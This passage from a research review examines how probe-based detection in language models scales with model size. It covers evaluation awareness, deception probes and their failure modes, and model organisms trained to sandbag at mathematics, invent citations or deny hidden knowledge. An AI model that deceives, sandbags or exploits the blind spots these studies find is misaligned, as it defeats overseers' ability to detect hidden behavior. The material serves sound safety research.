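Probe performance also depends heavily on the training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70% of a deception probe's performance to the instructions given to the model when collecting training examples. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that probes put heavy weight on surface features of their training data, while the directions that carried over were more abstract. When the probe used only components that a language model judged likely to carry over,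 it closed 78% of the gap to the best selection on an insider-trading test, but only 25% on sandbagging.

The clearest size comparison comes from Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, who tested Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main probes separated responses to instructions to answer honestly from responses to instructions to answer falsely. On ordinary text, every size had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then changed the style to, for example, pirate talk, Shakespearean English or slang:

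| Training data | Test styles | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | All eight | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Ordinary text and four styles | The other four | 0.979 | 0.983 |

With narrow training data, the larger model's probe dropped to chance. After training on four styles, probes on both models did almost equally well on styles outside their training data. Kumar concludes that the training data, not model size, caused the worse result at 27B. This is convincing up to a point, because the larger model clearly still contained a readable signal.

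On ordinary text, the probe worked best at layer 33 of 34 in the 4B model and layer 27 of 62 in the 27B model. If the style tests used those layers, they compared the end of one network with the middle of another, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of size. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labeled deceptive may also be mislabeled, because the models sometimes answered correctly despite being told to lie. The probe may therefore detect the instruction to lie more than deception in the response.

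Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because a probe needed about five principal components to exceed an AUROC of 0.9 at every size. That argument is weak because a linear probe on five components still computes one weighted sum, which corresponds to a single direction. The failed transfers between kinds of deception are stronger evidence. Switching to the best layer for the new dataset still left an AUROC gap of 0.336 at 12B and 0.425 at 27B.

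### True, or commonly believed

A probe that transfers well among simple facts may still be detecting common belief instead of truth, a worry raised by Levinstein and Herrmann. In Marks and Tegmark's data, the true statements are also the commonly believed ones, so a probe for either property could carry over from cities to Spanish words equally well. Marks and Tegmark list this as a limitation of their work. Distinguishing the two properties requires statements where belief and truth differ, such as the popular but false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

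*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers a partial test by comparing false statements that people in some past era believed with false statements that they didn't. The direction separating these two groups was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not simply detecting that somebody once believed a claim. But beliefs abandoned centuries ago can't show whether the probe detects what most people believe today, which is harder to rule out.

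Other work suggests that probes detect what the model has come to believe. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained false facts into models and compared the resulting activations with those for true statements. Even probes trained specifically to find the implanted falsehoods could not detect the most plausible ones. The implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers and found that the scores predicted whether a model would take an answer back. It attributes some failed transfers to the probes following the model's belief, which can differ from the correct answer.

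Better transfer in larger models helps an auditor who wants to know what a model believes, but it doesn't make the probe a better guide to the facts. A model trained on human text will usually accept what most people accept, and nobody has yet shown that larger models represent truth and common belief more distinctly.

### Which kinds of transfer improve with size

| Kind of transfer | Evidence on model size |
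|---|---|
| Between simple factual subjects | Better in LLaMA-2 13B and 70B than in 7B, with little difference between the larger two on the main test |
| From plain to negated statements | Usually better in more capable Llama models, but sensitive to the layer |
| To "and", "or" and exam questions | Works at 8B, with no size comparison |
| To different tasks | Slightly better at 13B than at 7B, possibly because the model knows more |
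| To new wording or style | No reliable improvement, and some results are worse in larger models |
| Between kinds of deception | No improvement shown from 1B to 27B, but strong results in one 70B model |

In experiments that varied both training data and model size, more varied data helped more than a larger model. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiments, going from one training dataset to 41 raised accuracy on other tasks by 15 to 20 percentage points, depending on the type of probe, while going from the 7B to the 13B model added about 3. In Kumar's experiments, adding four writing styles to the training data raised AUROC by 0.22 at 4B and 0.50 at 27B. A team that needs a probe to work on unfamiliar text should therefore try more varied training data before relying on a larger model.

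## Whether other properties are easier to read in larger models

Probes for truth, places, dates and the answer a reasoning model is about to give are more accurate on larger models. But probes predict ordinary wrong answers about equally badly at every size, and in one study they were worse at distinguishing what a larger model knows from what it doesn't. Studies of whether models recognize a test have reported opposite trends as models get larger, and the wording of the prompts alone can produce either trend.

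### Place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the names of places and of works such as songs and films. They then tried to predict where each place is, or when each work came out, from the activation at the last token of its name.

These labels are numbers, so they used ridge regression, which chooses weights W to minimize

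‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A holds the activations, with one row per name, and Y holds the coordinates or dates. The second term penalizes large weights, which limits overfitting when the activation vectors have many dimensions. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the total squared error divided by the total squared deviation of the true values from their average. Suppose three films came out in 1960, 1980 and 2000 and a probe predicts 1965, 1980 and 1995. The squared errors add up to 50 and the squared deviations to 800, so R² is 0.94.

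The predictions improved through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. They were better in larger models. As with truth, the simplest explanation is that a larger model has learned where more places are. It may also be better at inferring locations from names, since a town whose name starts with "San" is more likely to be in California than in Maine.

A single R² can understate how much a model represents. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used the same data, with 29,503 dated works and 17,381 places in the United States, and probed Llama-2-7B at layer 16, halfway through the model. The method searched for any smooth functions of the year that a weighted sum of the activations could predict, rather than only the year itself, and it found several. The activations seem to trace a curve through several dimensions as the date changes, and a probe for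 the year itself measures only one of those dimensions.

### Whether the model knows an answer

A probe can predict whether a model will be able to answer a question, rather than whether a statement is true. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* tested this with questions about facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asked in Arabic and English. The study compared the facts each model knew, by the 75% rule described earlier, with those for which none of the model's eight answers was right. It used 5,000 facts per model, balanced between the two groups and the two languages. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

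| Model | Best layer | Relative depth | AUROC | Probe error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.50 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 33 of 48 | 0.69 | 0.923 | 0.077 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 39 of 60 | 0.65 | 0.890 | 0.110 |

The curves were fairly flat from the middle of each network onward, so exactly where each one peaks matters little. Wording explains little of the result, since AUROC was about 0.5 at the first layer, at most 0.58 for a classifier using only the question's length, and at most 0.60 for one using only the subject's popularity.

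Probe error more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest. With 5,000 facts, the random choice of facts would typically shift an AUROC near 0.9 by about 0.005, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. But the comparison covers only three models, and only the two Gemma models share a family. The researchers suggest that a larger model's knowledge is harder to read linearly from a single activation, but other explanations seem at least as likely.

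The known facts differed between the models, and the larger model's were probably harder to recognize as known. For Gemma-4-12B, 6.5% of the facts counted as known in Arabic and 10.0% in English, compared with 12.9% and 17.0% for the 31B model. Judging by the reported overlaps, roughly half of the 31B model's known facts were also in the 12B model's set. The 31B model has presumably learned the other half less firmly, so those facts should look more like unknown ones.

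A modest difference between familiar and newly learned facts would be enough to produce the observed AUROC of 0.890. AUROC is an average over pairs, so the score for a mixed group of known facts is the average of the scores for its parts. If the probe still separated the familiar half from the unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.923, it would need to score 0.857 on the newly learned half.

The unknown facts may also have become harder to recognize as unknown. At least 80% of the collection was still unknown to the 31B model, and 98% of those facts were unknown to the 12B model too, so the group changed little. But a larger model has probably been trained on text about more of the subjects, so a question can look familiar even when the model lacks the answer.

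Grading errors could also contribute. When another model checked the automatic grading, it found errors in 4.6% of cases for Llama and 5.8% for Gemma-4-12B, mostly right answers marked wrong. The more questions a model answers correctly, the more right answers can be marked wrong, which puts more known facts in the "unknown" group.

As with truth probes, a fairer comparison would use only facts that both Gemma models know and facts that neither knows. The researchers already have the labels for this test.

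This result is compatible with truth probes making fewer errors on larger models, which may happen because larger models have learned more of the test facts. That wouldn't help a probe that separates known facts from unknown ones, because a fact the model learns moves from the unknown group to the known one.

### Predicting a wrong answer

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations, false answers that a model presents as fact. They asked seven models 500 trivia questions, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained probes on the activation just before the answer began. For comparison, they calculated the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, which is only possible once it has answered.

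| Model | Correct answers | Relative depth of best layer | Probe AUROC before the answer | AUROC of the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13% | 0.09 | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 10% | 0.45 | 0.481 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21% | 0.00 | 0.631 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33% | 0.47 | 0.663 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29% | 0.59 | 0.658 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 44% | 0.25 | 0.603 | 0.761 |
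| Qwen2.5-7B | 64% | 0.85 | 0.630 | 0.752 |

Probe performance shows no steady trend with model size. The two models with about 1.5 billion parameters have the best probes, and the probe on the smallest model does slightly better than the one on Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 Small gave only about 66 right answers, so the AUROC of its probe has a typical error of about 0.04. These data are too noisy to establish the threshold of 400 million parameters below which Roy and colleagues conclude that models contain no reliable signal.

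The models' confidence did become more informative with size, and it beat the probe in every model from 410M upward, even when the probe could also read the first few tokens of the answer. The paper's abstract gives the gap for Pythia-6.9B as 0.157, but the AUROCs it reports for the two methods, 0.660 and 0.761, differ by 0.101.

The best layers are scattered, and Roy and colleagues flag two of them as anomalies. Pythia-6.9B peaks at a quarter of its depth, much earlier than the 1.4B model in the same family. Pythia-410M peaks at its token embeddings, before the first layer, which they say may come from a fault in how they extracted the activations. Either a fault or noise seems likely to explain this peak. The final token's embedding can't contain anything about the rest of the question, so if every prompt ended with the same token, the probe would have had identical inputs for all 500 questions.

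These AUROCs are far below the 0.89 to 0.95 for telling known facts from unknown ones, although the two tasks are similar. The earlier study had ten times as many examples and left out facts that a model got right only some of the time. Roy and colleagues included such facts and labeled each question by a single answer, so some of their labels depend on luck.

They also tried to correct wrong answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations, but this corrected none in any model. This doesn't prove that the models ignore the direction, because making a model more confident can't supply a fact it never learned, such as who won a tournament.

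### Spelling before and after a question

Whether readability grows with size can depend on which token the probe reads. Acharya and colleagues showed this in 16 models, from 0.6B to 14B parameters, with questions about spelling, such as a word's last letter. They probed each model both at the word itself, in a sentence that asked nothing about it ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence"), and at the end of a prompt that asked for the letter. They measured how far each probe's accuracy exceeded that of the best guess from simple features of the word, such as its length and the set of letters it contains.

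Probes at the word itself could read its first letter, last letter and most frequent letter in all 16 models. About 70% of this signal was already in the token embeddings. The signal didn't grow reliably with model size. Its correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.47 for the last letter, which could be chance with 16 models, and close to zero for the other two.

The question added a second signal, which did grow with model size. For the last letter, the difference in accuracy between prompts with and without the question rose by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, entirely because of the second half of the layers. Accuracy also had a bump about a tenth of the way through the layers, but for the last letter it was about the same height in every model. Acharya and colleagues suggest that attention simply copies the spelling from the word to the tokens next to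 it.

In Qwen3-0.6B, the last letter was easier to read at the word (31 points above the baseline) than at the end of the question (26 points). In the 14B Phi-4 model, the order reversed, with 34 points at the word and 43 at the end of the question. The larger model must therefore do more than copy what a linear probe can find at the word. It might combine information from several tokens, work out the answer, or put it in a more readable form, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

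The late signal is specific to the question, since most of the gain for the last letter disappeared when the prompt asked about another property of the word. So the probe is probably reading, in part, the answer the model is about to give, as with the late peak for arithmetic when the prompt ended in "Answer:". If so, the trend with size shows that larger models are better at spelling questions, not that they store spelling more readably.

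### The answer a reasoning model is heading for

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before the model gave its answer, which of four multiple-choice options it would choose, whether or not that option was correct.

A linear probe on a single token mostly failed. In DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters), it was right 32% of the time, compared with 28% for a probe trained on random labels. An attention probe was right 88% of the time. It learns which tokens matter, averages the activations with more weight on those tokens, and applies a linear classifier to the average. The model's intended answer is apparently readable at only a few tokens, so a probe has to find them.

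The answer was readable from layer 20 onward, a third of the way through R1, and the best probe read layer 32 of 61. These are the average accuracies over the whole chain of thought for R1 and for four smaller models trained to imitate it:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55% |
| 7B | 64% |
| 14B | 72% |
| 32B | 73% |
| 671B | 88% |

Probes clearly did better on larger models, but mostly early in the reasoning. The gap was large at the start because larger models could often recall the answer immediately, and a probe can't read an answer that a small model hasn't reached yet. Near the end, probes on all five models were close to perfect. In R1, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from the first step of reasoning to the last in 215 of 522 responses. On one history question, the model went through all four options three times while the probe's prediction never changed.

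R1's results on harder questions support this explanation. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy averaged 68% and rose gradually as the model reasoned. The probe was less accurate than on easier questions partly because Boppana and colleagues had trained it on the easier ones.

The comparison between the smaller models is less certain than the table suggests. Probes at most layers of the 14B model failed completely, and the researchers suspect a training problem. In R1, the probe's accuracy ranged from 25% to 88% depending on its training settings, so a poor choice of settings could make a model look unreadable when it isn't.

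### Two studies of test recognition

A model that recognizes a test could behave better during it than in ordinary use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that it follows a power law across 15 models from 0.27B to 70B. The following year, Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models and found no such law. Both used nearly the same method:

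1. Take 203 synthetic items that contrast a test with ordinary use. One asks, "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?"
2. At each layer, compute the difference-of-means direction from ordinary use to tests.
3. Run the model on 400 other texts, half of them test questions and half ordinary requests, such as one for a lecture on project planning. Score every token along the direction and average the scores for each text.
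4. Calculate AUROC at every layer and keep the best one.

Manek got these results:

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
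| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

AUROC rises and falls in Qwen2.5 and declines steadily in Gemma 2. A 1B model has the highest score. With 400 texts, each AUROC has a typical error of about 0.025, so the decline in Gemma 2 is too large to be explained by the choice of texts.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Chaudhary and colleagues based their law on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and GPT-OSS models, none of which Manek tested. Both studies probed Qwen2.5, and neither found a steady rise with size in that family. Chaudhary and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because its pattern looked anomalous and earlier work had found some test questions in Qwen models' training data.

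That earlier work concerned mathematics benchmarks, so Manek tested whether the models had memorized the 400 texts. Given the first 60% of a text, no model reproduced the rest with much accuracy, and Qwen did no better than the other families. These texts were also harder for all the models to predict than similar ones. Simple memorization is therefore a weak reason to exclude Qwen, and excluding a family that doesn't fit a law makes the law look more general than it is.

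Apart from Qwen, the study names only two Llama models, two Phi-3 models, one GPT-OSS model and five Gemma 3 models. That makes ten, so the count of 15 probably includes the Qwen models. Of these families, only Gemma 3 has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend, and its largest model was an outlier that peaked at layer 3. The rest of the trend compares models from different families, which also differ in training data and chat format. Chat format alone can matter a lot, since GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default format than with two alternatives.

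The scoring also hides whether a probe ranks the texts correctly or backwards. Chaudhary and colleagues used the distance of AUROC from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2 gets the same score as 0.8. Manek also disregards which way the direction points, because the method builds it at one token and applies it to all of them. In Manek's study that token is the answer to a multiple-choice item, such as "A" or "B", and a direction that separates those answers doesn't necessarily represent the same thing at the other tokens of a text.

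### The prompt can decide the trend

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the result depends on the wording used to build the direction. He wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use. Pairing each test wording with each ordinary-use wording gave 36 directions per model, all built from the same tasks. He scored these directions on the same 400 texts.

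In the four Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 7B, the correlation between score and the logarithm of size was +0.94 with one combination of wordings and −0.82 with another that differed only in the wording for ordinary use. Of the 36 combinations, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. The correlations from both earlier studies fall within this range.

Four models are very few for a correlation, so Noël checked whether the slopes were noise. When he split the 400 texts in half, each combination gave similar slopes on both halves. The trend is therefore repeatable for a given wording, but it depends on the wording. He also found both positive and negative trends in Qwen3 and OLMo-2 models, though most combinations there gave positive ones.

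Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in their scores. Much more came from wordings affecting some models differently from others. A measurement using a single combination ranked the models with a reliability of 0.018, where 1 is perfect. Adding test texts without limit would raise this only to 0.021, while adding wordings could raise it to 0.541. Averaged over all the wordings, the four Qwen models' scores differed by at most 0.023, compared with 0.102 in Manek's results.

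Noël designed the 36 combinations himself, so another set could give a somewhat different range. Even so, one set of prompts is not enough to establish either the power law or the decline in Gemma 2 as a fact about the models.

### What a peak in the first layers can mean

The peak in Qwen2.5-14B is at the token embeddings, where no token has received information from the others. The model has 48 layers, so the peak's relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1, and Manek read each layer's activations before attention. The peak is too early for Manek's suggested explanation, that larger models may represent the difference between tests and ordinary use more abstractly, which would make it available in earlier layers.

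The direction at that point can't represent evaluation either. The embedding at an answer token depends only on which letter it is. Let E(A) and E(B) be the embeddings of the two letters, and let p and q be the shares of test and ordinary-use examples that end in "A". The difference between the averages is then

(p − q)(E(A) − E(B))

The probe's direction is just the difference between two letters, multiplied by a number. The probe gives every token a fixed score along this direction and averages the scores, so it responds only to which words a text contains and how often. An AUROC of 0.754 from such a probe shows that the two kinds of text use different words. Only the test questions are multiple-choice, so the option letters alone might account for much of that difference.

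In the 32B model, the peak comes after a single layer. Attention could have combined some words by then, but one layer is very little processing for working out a prompt's purpose. If an early peak does reflect more than single words, the probe should beat a text-only classifier. Noël found that directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

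The shift from late to early layers may therefore occur simply because the later layers of a large model happen to respond weakly to one set of prompts, which leaves the first layers scoring highest on word cues. The strength of those cues must vary between models, because no layer of the 7B model scored above 0.690.

Word and format cues can mislead probes in later layers too. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Another model then rewrote user requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answer options. At layer 24 of 32, the probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as benchmark questions, and the figure was almost the same from layer 8 to the last layer. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding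 to the layout.

Devbunova then added rewritten requests and conversational test items to the training data. The share of rewritten requests that the probe misclassified as tests fell to 7.2%, and it classified all the conversational items correctly. She concludes that the probe had learned the underlying difference. However, the conversational items were all opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and an opening line rarely shows that it is part of a test, so the probe may have learned the style of that dataset instead.

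*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a more careful way to build the direction, using 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. This removes many accidental differences from the training examples. But the probe's test texts came from separate sources, including real user chats and mathematics problems, so format could still help to separate them. A convincing comparison of model sizes would need matched texts for both training and testing, and many different wordings.

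### The properties compared

| Property | Models | Where it reads best | Trend with size | Main doubt about the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time | Llama-2, 7B to 70B | From about halfway onward | Better | Larger models know more places and dates |
| Known or unknown fact | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4 12B and 31B | 0.50 to 0.69 of depth | Worse | Each model has different known facts |
| Coming wrong answer | Seven models, 117M to 7B | Anywhere from 0 to 0.85 | None | Few questions and two suspicious peaks |
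| Spelling, at the word | 16 models, 0.6B to 14B | Mostly present in the embeddings | Roughly flat | A small rise is possible for the last letter |
| Spelling, after a question | The same 16 models | Second half of the network in larger models | Better | The probe may read the coming answer |
| Final answer during reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models, 1.5B to 671B | About halfway in R1 | Better early in the reasoning | Larger models settle on an answer sooner |
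| Evaluation awareness | Models from 0.27B to 70B | Anywhere from the first layer to the last | Up, down or mixed | The wording of the prompts can reverse it |

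## Whether probes still read the belief when a model lies

Probes can often still detect a model's belief when its output is false. But they may also respond to the instruction to lie, the role the model is playing or the answer it is giving. When a prompt tells a model to lie, detectors work better on more capable models. The same detectors do much worse on models trained to hide something, and there is little evidence on how their performance on those models changes with model size.

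### What honest text can't show

When a model answers honestly, its belief and its answer agree, so a probe trained on honest answers may read either one. Suppose that an activation contains two numbers. One is 1 if the model believes that the right answer to a question is "yes" and −1 if it believes "no". The other is 1 if the model is answering "yes" and −1 if it is answering "no". If the model knows every answer, three probes would separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions this well:

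| Weight on belief | Weight on answer | AUROC when the model is honest | AUROC when it always lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When a probe is trained on honest answers, what the model believes always matches what it says. The probe could therefore read the belief, the answer, or an equal mix of the two, and tests on honest answers can't distinguish these cases. Logistic regression would arrive at the equal mix, because nothing in the training data favors either one.

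*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that a probe that scored 0.985 by reading the model's output dropped to chance in a test that separated the output from the belief. Another method passed that test. It compares the activation at the correct option of a multiple-choice question with the activations at the wrong options, and averages the difference over questions the model knows. When eight models were told to answer against their knowledge, the method still picked the right option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.25. On questions the models didn't know, its accuracy was only 0.28 to 0.40, so it wasn't just recognizing what correct options look like.

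### Which layers keep the knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 35 + 12 = 47 and accepts 35 + 12 = 57.

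The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, using questions on which the two disagree. An AUROC of 1 means the probe follows the model's knowledge, and 0 means it follows the output. In the middle layers, probes usually followed the knowledge. Probes in later layers were less predictable, and some followed the output.

The last layer still contained the knowledge. When the researchers trained a probe on Bob's own prompts with the right answers as labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 at the last layer, compared with 0.867 on Alice's prompts. The late failures therefore came from probes that had learned the wrong signal, so the layer where a probe scores best on honest text may be too late to read the belief when the model lies. Mallen and colleagues recommend the earliest layer where a probe reaches 95% of its best margin over chance. If the best AUROC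 is 0.90, that is the first layer to reach 0.88.

The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between following Bob's answers and following the truth. In a harder test, probes trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest reached an AUROC of at most 0.79. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the best probe recovered about three quarters of the gap. This share was larger for more capable base models.

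However, these models may not be lying. Several of the prompts ask what Bob thinks, and a model that has learned Bob's mistakes answers correctly when it repeats them. The experiment is better evidence that models keep their knowledge when their output changes than that probes can detect lies.

### A detection rate that fell

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B. For their main probe, they placed the same facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and trained logistic regression to tell which instruction preceded them. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores for its tokens. They reported that the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses with a cutoff meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses.

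Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary by the same team, reports that the probe sometimes fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. The probe also scored ordinary chat much lower than other responses, which suggests that it partly detects text about deception. GPT-4o did about as well by reading the transcripts, so these tests didn't require access to a hidden belief.

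Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute later found that the released code set the cutoff incorrectly. It used the 99th percentile of all token scores in the ordinary chats, but a response's score is the average over its tokens. Correcting this lowered the detection rate on the role-play dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

The size of the drop is surprising, because averages are usually less extreme than single tokens, so the corrected cutoff should be lower and the detection rate higher. Short responses could explain it. Suppose 98 chats have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two chats have five tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 0.1% of the tokens score 3, so the token method puts the cutoff near 0. But 2% of the chats average 3, so the corrected cutoff has to be about 3 to limit false alarms to 1%.

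The correction doesn't affect the reported AUROCs, but it matters for anyone who wants to use the probe as an alarm.

### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors improve as models become more capable. They compared four:

| Detector | How it works |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge | GPT-5.5 Pro reads the transcript and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied |
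| Apollo probe | Follows the main probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with a new probe for each model |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Asks "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at the model's yes or no |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and uses the probabilities of the model's answers |

The Did-You-Lie probe, which was new, was trained on questions about which country a city is in, with instructions to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. For both probes, the layer and the type of classifier came from a search over settings. The classifier could be a small neural network, so the probes weren't always linear.

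The test used trivia questions, with 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that use instructions, pressure or role-play to encourage lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged. To check what the model believed, the researchers kept a question only if the model answered it correctly under a neutral prompt. This left about 5,000 examples.

The 31 models had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors improved with capability, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The measure of capability was an index of benchmark results, though, and it differs a lot from size. Llama-3.3-70B scores 14 on it, while Qwen3.5-4B scores 27. Comparing sizes within a family gives a less regular picture of the two probes' balanced accuracy:

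| Model | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The probes usually do better on larger models, but both did worse on Qwen3-32B than on the 14B model. The Did-You-Lie probe also did poorly on Gemma 4 31B, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model tested. Balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, so some of these drops may come from a badly placed cutoff rather than a weaker signal.

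Written reasoning explains the judge's improvement more simply. The judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer, and at least 0.74 on all the others. Those four models also rank low on the capability index, which strengthens the correlation.

### Separating a lie from the instruction to lie

In that test, honest and false answers followed different system prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt's effect on the model without reading the model's belief about the trivia question. Part of the improvement with capability may therefore come from better models representing the instruction to lie more clearly.

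von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for this with 15 personas that reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Each model answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers then placed both answers after the persona's prompt, so that the prompt could no longer reveal which answer was false.

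They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, 13, appears in round brackets, while the wrong answer, 11, appears in square ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona's prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
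| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truth probe trained on simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both answers had the same prompt, the Did-You-Lie probe usually ranked the persona's false answer as more truthful than the correct one. The truth probe worked well on the personas, but it too ranked wrong answers that followed the instructions above correct answers that didn't.

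The new probe is a plain logistic regression on one layer. Its training data resemble the truth probe's, with an added topic and a set of questions where the system prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. Only half of the answers in that set follow the prompt, so the probe can't use obedience to tell true answers from false ones. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising. But the personas were absent from training, so its score of 0.976 on them is good evidence that the model's ordinary knowledge remained linearly readable while it played a role.

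Other confounding signals probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

### Models trained to lie

A deployed model that hides a goal won't usually have a prompt telling it to lie. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained model organisms, which carry the hidden behavior in their weights. They wrote a system prompt describing the behavior, collected the model's responses, had GPT-5.5 make small corrections, and then trained the model on the corrected responses without the prompt.

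The researchers made seven kinds of organism on each of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and kept 13 of the 14 because one didn't lie consistently. Some invent citations when they answer questions about AI safety, some deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, and some assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. For instance, when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, one of the organisms that assume the user is a woman uses the feminine form "allée".

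The detectors had to distinguish false denials from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age. These are the median results:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
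| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Did-You-Lie probe has clearly higher balanced accuracy than the Apollo probe, but both have an AUROC of 0.75. The Apollo probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but its cutoff, which came from ordinary chats, was in the wrong place.

To test whether fine-tuning caused the drop, the researchers used the system prompt about the user's gender to make a model without the fine-tuning tell the same lies. The Apollo probe was still at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so it fails on this kind of lie whether the lie comes from fine-tuning or a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened it.

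The study included no smaller or larger model organisms. The correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 describe only prompted lies, so they can't show that detectors would also improve on trained lies.

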